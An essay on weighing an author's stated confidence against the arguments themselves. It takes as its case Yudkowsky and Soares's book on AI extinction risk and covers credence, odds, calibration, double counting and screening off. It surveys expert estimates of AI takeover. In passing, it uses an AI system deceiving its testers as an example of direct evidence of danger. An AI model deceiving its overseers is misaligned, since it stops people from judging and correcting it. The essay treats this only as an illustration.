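# How Much Weight to Give an Author's Stated Confidence, Beyond the Arguments

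## The question and the notions it rests on

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book about artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. The title shortens their thesis, quoted in the GreaterWrong forum's *Book Review*, that if a company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

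Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for the thesis. They also say they are close to certain of it, though most other people who study the matter are not. A reader who has judged these reasons still has to decide how much weight to give that certainty. Philosophers who write about disagreement and statisticians who study how to combine expert opinions have both asked this kind of question.

### How sure the authors are, and how sure others are

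The two authors' confidence can't be reduced to a single number. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A miracle cure is possible, but nobody would mention it in the warning. On the same page, they expect people to die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes.

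The figures come from interviews. Soares told The Times that extinction is "at least 95%" likely on current trends, according to PanARMENIAN's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). In the New York Times profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), the reporter recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%. A note in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had credited Yudkowsky with 99.999%, and says that figure would be "an insane degree of confidence".

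Paul Christiano is at least as well placed to judge. He led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, then headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By 16 November, his estimates had risen. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press on at full speed. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a three-year figure near 50% if the AI companies take no proactive steps.

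Comparing 99.5% with 10% exaggerates the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas Christiano's 10% covers a single year and includes the possibility that nobody builds one in that time. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, an overall risk above 10% implies a risk above 30% if superintelligence is built that year. He is even closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on loss of control, since he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

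The outcomes differ as well. At a public lecture in Toronto, he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who wanted to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is a much less severe outcome than everyone dying. His most comparable estimates, from 2023 and reproduced on the companion website, are a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has by then irreversibly messed up its future. He has clearly grown more worried since then about how soon the danger could come, but 20% against 95% or more is still a real disagreement between people who know the same literature.

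Yann LeCun is about as sure in the other direction. He founded AMI Labs and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the deep learning work that led to today's systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he calls any estimate a wild guess and the catastrophe itself "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The campaign group PauseAI lists his view as "less likely than an asteroid". The JLW Newsletter (2026) puts his estimate below 0.01%, but it may have converted the asteroid remark into that number itself.

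Most estimates fall between these poles. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In the large survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so roughly half or more gave a lower chance.

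### Claim, argument and confidence

A reader of the book receives a claim, an argument for it, and a report of how strongly the authors believe it. The claim is the conditional in the title, and the stated confidence is the 95% or the 99.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares give a short form of the argument in *Are you just pessimistic?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed at some point. They add that current methods give people very little power to choose what sort of future those AIs will steer towards, and that most of the many possible directions are bad for us.

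The last two notions are distinct, because people can make the same argument with very different degrees of belief. They are easy to confuse because a forceful argument sounds confident. The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks the book's reasoning into three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to; it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect; and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. If the conclusion needs all three, a person who holds each at 85%, given the ones before it, would be about 61% confident in the conclusion. To be 99.5% confident, they would have to hold each at about 99.8%. A person at either level of confidence could write out the same three premises and defend them in the same words.

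The book's reception shows how often readers separate its claim from its authors' confidence in that claim. The Argument's reviewer finds the first premise plainly right and was uncertain about the second both before and after reading. The same reviewer adds two unstated premises that the authors barely argue: that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, worries about superintelligence herself but thinks the certainty depends on a fast takeoff, meaning a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not need a fast takeoff, and she disagrees. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, presents the standard case for AI danger sympathetically, guesses that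 MIRI's probability is around 95 to 99%, and puts his own below 25%. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are harsher. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they regard the book as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and reject it. Reviewers also disagree about whether the authors meant to argue for their level of confidence or only for the claim.

Once a reader has weighed the arguments, should the author's confidence move the reader's belief any further, and if so, how far? The question applies equally to a reader who has heard LeCun's arguments and wonders what to make of his confidence.

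### Credence, odds and the size of an update

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim thinks it as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten balls. Christiano's 4% is a credence, which he describes as a way of stating his subjective beliefs. He doesn't claim to have a model that yields precise or stable estimates.

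The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds carry the same information as percentages, but they make differences near certainty easier to see.

| Who | Stated probability | Of what | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist (in Axios) | 99.99% | AI brings about doom | 9,999 to 1 |
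| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he is talking to | 199 to 1 |
| Soares | at least 95% | human extinction, on current trends | at least 19 to 1 |
| Christiano, 2023 | 20% | most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 1 to 4 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | about 10% | AI takeover within a year | about 1 to 9 |
| LeCun, by the newsletter's figure | under 0.01% | AI brings about doom | under 1 to 9,999 |

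Yudkowsky's 99.5% means odds about ten times higher than Soares's 95%, though the two percentages look close. The 99.999% that the authors call insane means odds some five hundred times higher than Yudkowsky's.

Odds also make it simple to learn from evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

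Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs, then comes down to one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. If ten of a hundred claims are true, and a kind of evidence turns up for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, it will turn up for six true claims and eighteen false ones. Six of those twenty-four claims, or 25%, are true.

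An author's stated confidence can go into this formula like any other evidence. The reader asks how much more often an author of this sort would report 99.5% if the claim were true than if it were false. There is one complication, which is that the reader has already used the argument. Both probabilities therefore have to take the argument as given:

P(author reports 99.5% | claim true, this argument) ÷ P(author reports 99.5% | claim false, this argument)

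If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate doesn't change. The ratio is above 1 if people who produce such arguments become this certain more readily when they are right, and below 1 if extreme certainty is more common among those who are wrong. A reader who starts at 10% needs a ratio of about 1,800 to reach Yudkowsky's 99.5%, because the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 199:1. Reaching Soares's 95% requires a ratio of 171.

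### Calibration and higher-order evidence

The right ratio depends partly on the author's calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a 90% probability, nine in ten of them come true. At 99.5%, one in two hundred turns out false. Nobody can check calibration on one claim. If superintelligence arrives and people survive, an author who was 99.5% sure they would die may still be well calibrated, because this could be the one case in two hundred. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to check the prediction. Any estimate of an author's calibration on AI doom therefore has to come from other predictions, made by that author or by people who were equally sure of something else.

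Evidence of this sort is called higher-order evidence. It is about how well someone has judged the evidence, rather than directly about the claim. For example, an AI system's deception of its testers is direct evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If the person interpreting the test has not slept for two days, that affects how far to trust the interpretation but doesn't change the test result.

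Collier writes in her review that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed programmers would craft AIs by hand, and concluded that the AIs' values would be alien and uncontrollable. The book reaches the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that developers now grow AIs through opaque training. Her point doesn't settle what a superintelligence would want, but it gives readers a reason to doubt that the authors' confidence responds to evidence as it should. The authors can reply, as Collier anticipates, that the essential dynamics of superintelligence may not depend on how people build it, in which case we would expect their conclusion to stay the same.

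A poor judge's certainty is only weak evidence for a claim, but it isn't evidence against the claim. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, published in The Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that one can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

### Two simple answers

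Yudkowsky and Soares themselves answer that readers should judge only the arguments. On the companion website, they imagine a reader who has heard hopeful stories from one side and frightening stories from the other, and who settles on a middling probability. They reply with the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Anyone could fill one book with stories in which this comes true and another with stories in which it doesn't, but it would be silly to settle on 50%, because the prediction is far too specific. They write that "what matters is the arguments themselves", not anyone's tendency towards optimism or pessimism. The rule is attractive because it treats famous and unknown authors alike. It also means that The Argument's reviewer, who remained uncertain after reading the book, need not give any additional weight to its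 authors' confidence.

Many readers cannot follow that advice very far. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a discussion of the book on a University of Texas website, says that with so many experts in disagreement its writers "cannot comfortably judge the validity" of much of the argument. For people in that position the natural rule is "trust those who know most". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies a version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book. He admits that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares did, says that the least he can do is update (revise his credence), and tells his readers to do the same.

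It is hard to choose whom to defer to. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, and Collier, who is critical of the book, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field". LeCun and Bengio both helped invent the technology, and in 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put it above 80% that same year, up from about 20% two years earlier. A reader who starts at 10% and defers completely could end up with almost any estimate, depending on whom they choose.

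In the formula, the first answer sets the likelihood ratio of stated confidence to 1 for every author and subject. The second makes it so large that the reader's starting odds hardly matter.

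## What a stated probability reports

Readers need to know what an author meant by "99%" before they can decide how much weight to give it as evidence. Some authors give the number they reached on their own, while others have already adjusted theirs for what everyone else thinks. Some are predicting what will happen, and others what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. Many leave out the chance that their whole argument is wrong.

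### Personal and all-things-considered credence

A personal credence is what someone would believe from their own reasoning, before allowing for others' opinions, while an all-things-considered credence also takes those opinions into account. *Independent impressions*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that calls a personal credence an "independent impression", explains that such a belief can take in other people's reasons, but "not the mere fact that they believe what they believe". Yudkowsky's personal credence can therefore reflect every argument Christiano has made, but not the fact that Christiano arrived at 20%.

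The forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that people had no accepted name for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Without the distinction, people who try to learn from each other can count the same opinion twice.

Gregory Lewis, who argues for deferring heavily to experts, gives an example in which Adam, Beatrice and Charlie are equally good judges of some claim. Adam's personal credence is 0.8, and the other two have 0.4 each, so the average is 0.53. Suppose Beatrice hears Adam's view first, moves halfway towards it and announces 0.6. If Charlie then averages Adam's 0.8, Beatrice's 0.6 and his own 0.4, he gets 0.6. Half of Beatrice's number came from Adam's opinion, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

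The error can get much bigger when one very confident author has many readers. Suppose the author is at 99% and nine readers each have a personal credence of 10%. Each reader moves halfway to the author's number and then reports "about 55%". A newcomer who averages all ten reports will get 59%, while the average of the ten personal credences is 19%. The newcomer thinks that most informed people lean towards the claim, when only the author believes it and the other nine have deferred to him.

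Double counting can also make a danger look smaller. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares recounts that Hinton tells world leaders there is at least a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Hinton has also said that his own number is more like 50%, and that he lowers it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. Soares presents this as an example of people fearing to sound alarmist. That may be part of it, but lowering an estimate because well-informed colleagues disagree is also how one turns a personal credence into an all-things-considered one. A reader who averages Hinton's 10% with those colleagues' estimates counts their doubts twice.

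Yudkowsky's 99.5% could be a personal credence or an all-things-considered one. If it is personal, a reader can treat it and Christiano's 20% as separate opinions and decide how to combine them. If it is all-things-considered, Yudkowsky has already thought about the disagreement and concluded that it should hardly change his estimate. A reader may find his reasoning about AI persuasive and still doubt that conclusion, because it is about how good other people's judgement is.

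*Independent impressions* asks people to say whether they are giving their personal belief or their all-things-considered one. It suggests using the all-things-considered belief for decisions but still being willing to report the personal one, so that members of a community don't drift into agreeing with each other. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone can keep the two separate for long, since each tends to influence the other.

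### "If anyone builds it" and "we will die"

In the same interview, Soares says that building superintelligence soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence". When the host later asks whether he feels afraid that AI will kill him and everyone he loves, he answers, "I expect it to." The first statement is about what would happen if superintelligence were built that way. The second also depends on whether governments and companies will stop in time, and Soares insists that they could.

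The two are connected by a simple product. If only a superintelligence could kill everyone, then

P(everyone dies) = P(somebody builds it) × P(everyone dies, if somebody builds it)

Someone who gives 98% to the conditional claim and 60% to anyone building the thing should put the overall risk at about 59%. Someone else might be sure that it will be built and give the conditional claim 59%. They would state the same overall risk but disagree about both underlying probabilities and about whether a ban would help much.

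An unconditional probability also commits an author to more than a conditional one. When Yudkowsky told the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him, he was, on a literal reading, at least 99.5% sure that somebody would build a superintelligence in the reporter's lifetime, and at least 99.5% sure that it would then kill him. Few people could defend that much confidence that it will be built, since that depends on politics as much as technology. It seems more likely that he was assuming it would be built, in which case 99.5% was his probability that it would kill the reporter if it were.

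*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, reproduces Yudkowsky's complaint about people who trade their "p(doom)", meaning their probability of an AI catastrophe. He wants "action-conditional doom" instead, the probability given what people do about it, and he adds that people with the same number may have wildly different models. The post's writer proposes separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk "all-things-considered", which here means only "unconditional" and doesn't involve other people's opinions. One commenter objects that developers won't be using present techniques by the time they reach superintelligence, so the conditional number could greatly overstate the real risk.

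On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a further confusion. Some people have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. If most people are in the second group but everyone assumes they're in the first, their pessimism could help cause a preventable disaster.

It matters which factor in the product an author is certain about. Soares's years of work on AI alignment are a reason to take him seriously about what a superintelligence would do, but much less of a reason to take his word on whether the United States and China can agree to a treaty.

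### Confidence inside an argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander imagines that the election forecasters at FiveThirtyEight build a model which gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Nobody should be that sure of the result. The model's output doesn't include the chance that someone made a programming mistake or that the polls were all off in the same direction, and that chance is far greater than one in a billion.

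Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

An expert who works out a probability from an argument gives only P(X given A). Suppose an author's argument makes disaster 99.9% likely, but there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case disaster would be 30% likely. The overall probability is 0.999 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 93%, which lowers the odds of disaster from 999 to 1 to about 13 to 1. The table shows results for other inputs, and its last row applies the same correction to someone who is nearly certain that AI is safe.

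| Disaster, if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Disaster, if flawed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10% | 30% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 30% | 99.2% |
| 99.9% | 30% | 30% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues note that it may change a moderate estimate only from 10% to 10.001%, while a very small one can grow a thousandfold. In their main example, a report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance of happening, the real risk is just over one in a million. They accept that their own argument might also be flawed, but even if it is 90% likely to be wrong, the estimate falls only to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the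 report's.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many other papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Ord and colleagues also describe the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator near New York. Part of it rested on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the machine started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were. They repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

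Physicists have stated more extreme probabilities than anybody writing about AI. Michelangelo Mangano co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN. In a talk at Oxford he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). For the sake of argument, Ord and colleagues allow that only one in ten thousand safety arguments of this quality has a serious error. Even then, an overall risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ would require the chance of disaster, given an error, to be below 10⁻³⁶. Nobody could know that, so the number makes sense only as confidence that assumes the argument is sound.

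An argument about what a superintelligence will want has no equations to check and no earlier cases to test it on, so putting the chance of a serious flaw at only 10% seems generous to its authors. They can still defend a number like 99% in two ways. One is to offer several independent arguments. Mangano's analysis argued that black holes should decay, that if they don't, they should be harmless for a second reason, and that if that reason fails, the survival of dense stars rules out the dangerous kind. The book's case, as The Argument breaks it down, instead fails if any one of its three premises is flawed.

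The other defence is that disaster is likely even if the argument fails, as in the fourth row of the table. Yudkowsky and Soares could point to their view that most possible futures are bad for us, but that view is one of the argument's premises and might be the one that is wrong.

Readers should apply the formula only to authors who haven't already applied it themselves. If Soares's "at least 95%" already includes his doubts about his reasoning, it would be a mistake to lower it again for the same doubts. With the 30% used above, someone who was 99.9% sure inside the argument and saw a 7% chance of a flaw would report 95% overall. A person could hold those views. To report 99.5% overall, the same person would have to put the chance of a flaw at about 0.6%.

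### Words, titles and numbers

"A death sentence" and "I expect it to" don't contain a number. People can expect something at 60% or at 99%, so a listener has to guess from Soares's tone which he means. Mangano's written analysis of black holes also gives no probability. It concludes that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could mean one in a billion or 10⁻⁴⁰.

People who agree on a phrase to express a probability may not mean the same thing by it. In 1951, CIA analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

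A book's title is even weaker evidence of how confident its authors are. Authors and publishers choose titles to attract attention, and adding "probably" to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" would have reduced sales whatever Yudkowsky and Soares believed. Readers who want to know how sure they are will learn more from places where they were answering that question.

Yudkowsky complains in his post that most people lack the training to express a p(doom) meaningfully, that his own intuitions are only rough log-odds, and that the figure has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". If he is right, readers shouldn't give much weight to the half a percentage point in his 99.5%. The forum post's writer recommends giving a range, which is more honest than a single figure and still clearer than "probably". Numbers have the advantage that other people can check them against each other, as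 with the 99.5% and the two claims it contains.

### Is 99% a modest number?

Some defenders of the book say that 99% isn't very confident. They measure belief in log-odds, where each doubling of the odds adds one unit. Even odds score 0, 99% scores 6.6, and 99.9999% scores about 20. Seven independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, are enough to get from 50% to just above 99%. People are also rightly more than 99% sure of many things. Ord and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky, note that nobody could run a lottery if we couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

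This arithmetic is correct, and it shows that some beliefs deserve 99% confidence. But most of the beliefs that people hold at 99% are ones that hardly any well-informed person rejects, so their good record is weak evidence about the few that several such people do reject. Nobody of Christiano's standing thinks that a given lottery ticket will probably win, whereas Christiano himself thought, when he gave his 20%, that most humans would probably survive the arrival of powerful AI.

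A defender can answer that the dissenters are making an identifiable mistake, such as putting too much hope in unknown ways for things to go well. That could be true, but then the 99% depends on how sure the defender is that they are mistaken. Someone who saw a 5% chance that Christiano's way of handling the unknowns was right, and would share his 20% estimate if it were, couldn't consistently be more than 96% sure of disaster. To stay at 99.5%, they would have to put the chance that he was right at about one in 160 or less.

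## Whether a full argument leaves confidence anything to add

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to judge the arguments and ignore how sure anyone is. Yudkowsky had already given a reason for this advice in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If he is right, a reader who fully understands an argument has very little left to learn from who made it or how sure they are. But he attached conditions that many readers of the book don't meet.

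### From truth to argument to belief

Yudkowsky imagines four people making surprising statements to a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, says something about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent, also makes a claim about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 10% likely. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics and argue for it. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Both say this is the best explanation they could give anyone. Arthur assigns 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

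So far, authority and argument seem to be equally strong evidence. They differ once Arthur asks for the missing information. If Barry and Charles then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, Barry keeps at most a small advantage. If David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials, David is still far ahead.

Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think the pavement 9% likely to be slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should think it 90% likely, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because in this example the night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Statisticians say that the sprinkler screens off the night. Yudkowsky puts argument and authority in a similar chain:

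truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and experts who see good arguments tend to believe the claims. If Arthur knows only what an expert believes, he can infer that there is probably a good argument, and from this that the claim is probably true. Once he knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief tells him nothing more:

P(truth given argument and expert) = P(truth given argument)

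An expert who responds only to the quality of an argument will be just as sure of a false claim as of a true one if the arguments for them are equally good. The likelihood ratio for stated confidence is then exactly 1.

The result assumes that truth affects the expert's belief only through the argument, that the reader has the whole argument, and that the reader judges its quality correctly. Yudkowsky acknowledges that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to a listener who can't follow them, and that Arthur can ignore Ernie's credentials only if Ernie has given every inferential step and all the support he relied on.

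He also thinks some reliance on authority always remains. A good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging one step of an argument can take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. He would therefore trust the same statement about probability slightly more from E. T. Jaynes, a leading theorist of the subject, than from himself. But he mentions that he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority". Nobody can use algebra to work out what a superintelligence would want, so we should expect an authority's knowledge and experience to matter more for AI risk than for probability theory.

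### Readers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones

Suppose 80% of the true claims in a field have a good argument behind them, and 20% of the false ones do. A reader who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true reads the argument for it and judges it good. The author, who can tell good arguments from bad ones 95% of the time, also judges it good. If the reader and the author err independently, the reader's credence should change as follows.

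| How often the reader judges arguments correctly | Credence after reading | Credence after adding the author's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 70% | 62% | 79% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

An author's stated confidence helps every reader except a perfect judge of arguments, and it helps a reader who is right 70% of the time quite a lot. Even with that help, no reader is right more than 80% of the time, because the author's confidence can only confirm that the argument is good, and some false claims also have good arguments.

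Readers in the top row do no better than chance. Scott Alexander describes being in roughly this position in his essay on "epistemic learned helplessness". When he was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and thought him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and they seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and whose theories couldn't all be true. He decided that if false arguments in a field convince him as easily as true ones, then being convinced isn't evidence, and he should stick with what he believed before or accept what the professors think.

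This weakens the case for going by the arguments alone, but it doesn't justify going by the author's confidence instead, since Velikovsky was confident too. The 77% in the table applies to an author who is an excellent judge of arguments, and a reader who can't judge the arguments needs some other reason to think the author is one. Professors of ancient history mostly agree about Velikovsky, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about AI risk.

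In a remark quoted by Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky told Dwarkesh Patel that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. He said that both men are honest and that "people can't figure out who's right". He meant this as a reason to doubt that people could check an alignment plan written by an AI. It is also a reason to doubt that his readers can judge his argument well enough for it to screen off his authority.

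### Knowing more and judging better

The other two assumptions fail for different reasons. Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, provides names for the experts involved, though his own subject was how beliefs should follow objective chances. A database expert deserves trust because they have more information than you. An analyst expert deserves trust because they are better at working out what a given body of information supports. The two call for different rules:

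database expert: P(claim, given that the expert's credence is x) = x

analyst expert: P(claim, given your evidence, and that the expert's credence on that evidence would be x) = x

A friend who has just looked out the window is a database expert on whether it is raining. A radiologist is an analyst expert for a patient who has the scan but can't interpret it.

Database experts can lose their advantage by publishing what they know. Yudkowsky is a database expert to someone who has read only *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because he has written much more elsewhere about why particular alignment proposals fail. He has much less of this advantage over Christiano, who knows that literature. Christiano says he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, so he may well know things about unreleased systems that Yudkowsky doesn't. If unpublished information is a reason to defer to anyone,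 it may be a reason to defer to Christiano, who is the less certain of the two.

Authors can also leave out the evidence against their view. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the first two parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are the best available explanation for a general audience of the basic case that AI might turn against people. He wasn't persuaded of the book's thesis, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't address counterarguments he considers crucial. A lay reader can't tell from the text whether they have good answers, so an informed critic's opinion is useful even to someone who has read the whole book.

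An analyst's advantage is harder to remove, because it doesn't consist of facts the analyst could write down. Kearl (2023), in *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence*, discusses apparent cases in which two people with the same evidence are justified in drawing different conclusions simply because their competences differ. A chess master and a beginner can look at the same position, and the master may be justified in thinking that White is winning while the beginner isn't. If the master explains why, the beginner may follow every move and still be unsure whether the explanation covers everything that matters.

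A chess master's belief about a position depends on more than the reader can assess in the argument, so the master's confidence is useful evidence. But we trust chess masters because they win games. An author can have the same feeling of insight without the skill, and the written argument will look much the same either way.

### Whether a judgment replaces its evidence

According to Yudkowsky's result, an expert's judgment adds nothing once we have the argument. Philosophers have also considered the reverse claim, that the evidence adds nothing once a person has judged it. In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) argues that the reverse claim is false and that several popular views about disagreement and self-doubt depend on it.

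The idea solves a puzzle about double counting. Suppose a sensible person looks at some evidence and judges that a claim is true. Everyone else can treat her judgment as a reason to believe the claim, so it seems that she can too. But if she adds the judgment to the evidence that produced it, she counts the same thing twice, and it would be odd for her to ignore her evidence. If the judgment screens off the evidence, she can use the judgment without double counting. Weatherson points out that she could also avoid double counting if the evidence screened off the judgment, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

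If judgments screen evidence, the book's argument no longer counts separately once a reader has judged it. The reader has only two opinions to weigh, their own and the authors', like readings from two thermometers. Weatherson argues that this assumption is needed for the view that equally able people should give each other's opinions equal weight. Without it, the reader can still use the argument itself to decide who has misjudged it.

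The best examples of confidence adding something to a full argument involve people who have reason to distrust themselves. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a medical resident who makes a diagnosis, learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours, and becomes less confident. The symptoms haven't changed, so it seems his confidence should depend on how good his judgment is.

Weatherson replies with the example of a doctor, Helen, who has been on duty for twelve hours. Doctors are typically too cautious by then, though Helen happens to be immune to this. She thinks a patient should probably get a certain dose of a drug, but the dose would be harmful on some realistic explanations of the symptoms, which tests would rule out. If her judgment counted and the evidence behind it didn't, she should correct for the excessive caution of tired doctors and prescribe without testing.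 Weatherson calls this a horrible breach of good medical practice, since she still has evidence that the drug might do harm. But Helen could become somewhat more confident in the drug and still order the tests, given how bad a mistake would be, so the example isn't decisive.

Weatherson's regress argument is stronger. If a judgment replaces the evidence behind it, then a second judgment, about how far to trust the first, should replace the first, and so on without end. He imagines a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When the fan is 75% confident that the home team will win, he should be 73% confident. But if he moves to 73% and treats that as a new judgment by the same overconfident person, he has to move to 71%, and he will keep going until he reaches 50%, even when he knows that the home team is much stronger. So the evidence about the teams still has to count for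 something. Readers who discount an author's confidence for overconfidence should likewise do so only once.

None of this restores the view that a full argument makes its author's confidence irrelevant. When Weatherson lists what a person has in a disagreement, he includes the evidence, her own judgment and the other person's. The view that an expert's opinion should replace everything else is harder to defend. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, criticises a strong conception of expert authority defended by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, and argues that only a weaker one is suitable for courts and other settings where people must publicly justify relying on experts.

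### Exchanging opinions without reasons

People can learn a lot from each other's credences alone. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' theorem, and have common knowledge of each other's credences in a claim, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The result holds even if they have seen very different evidence and neither reveals it.

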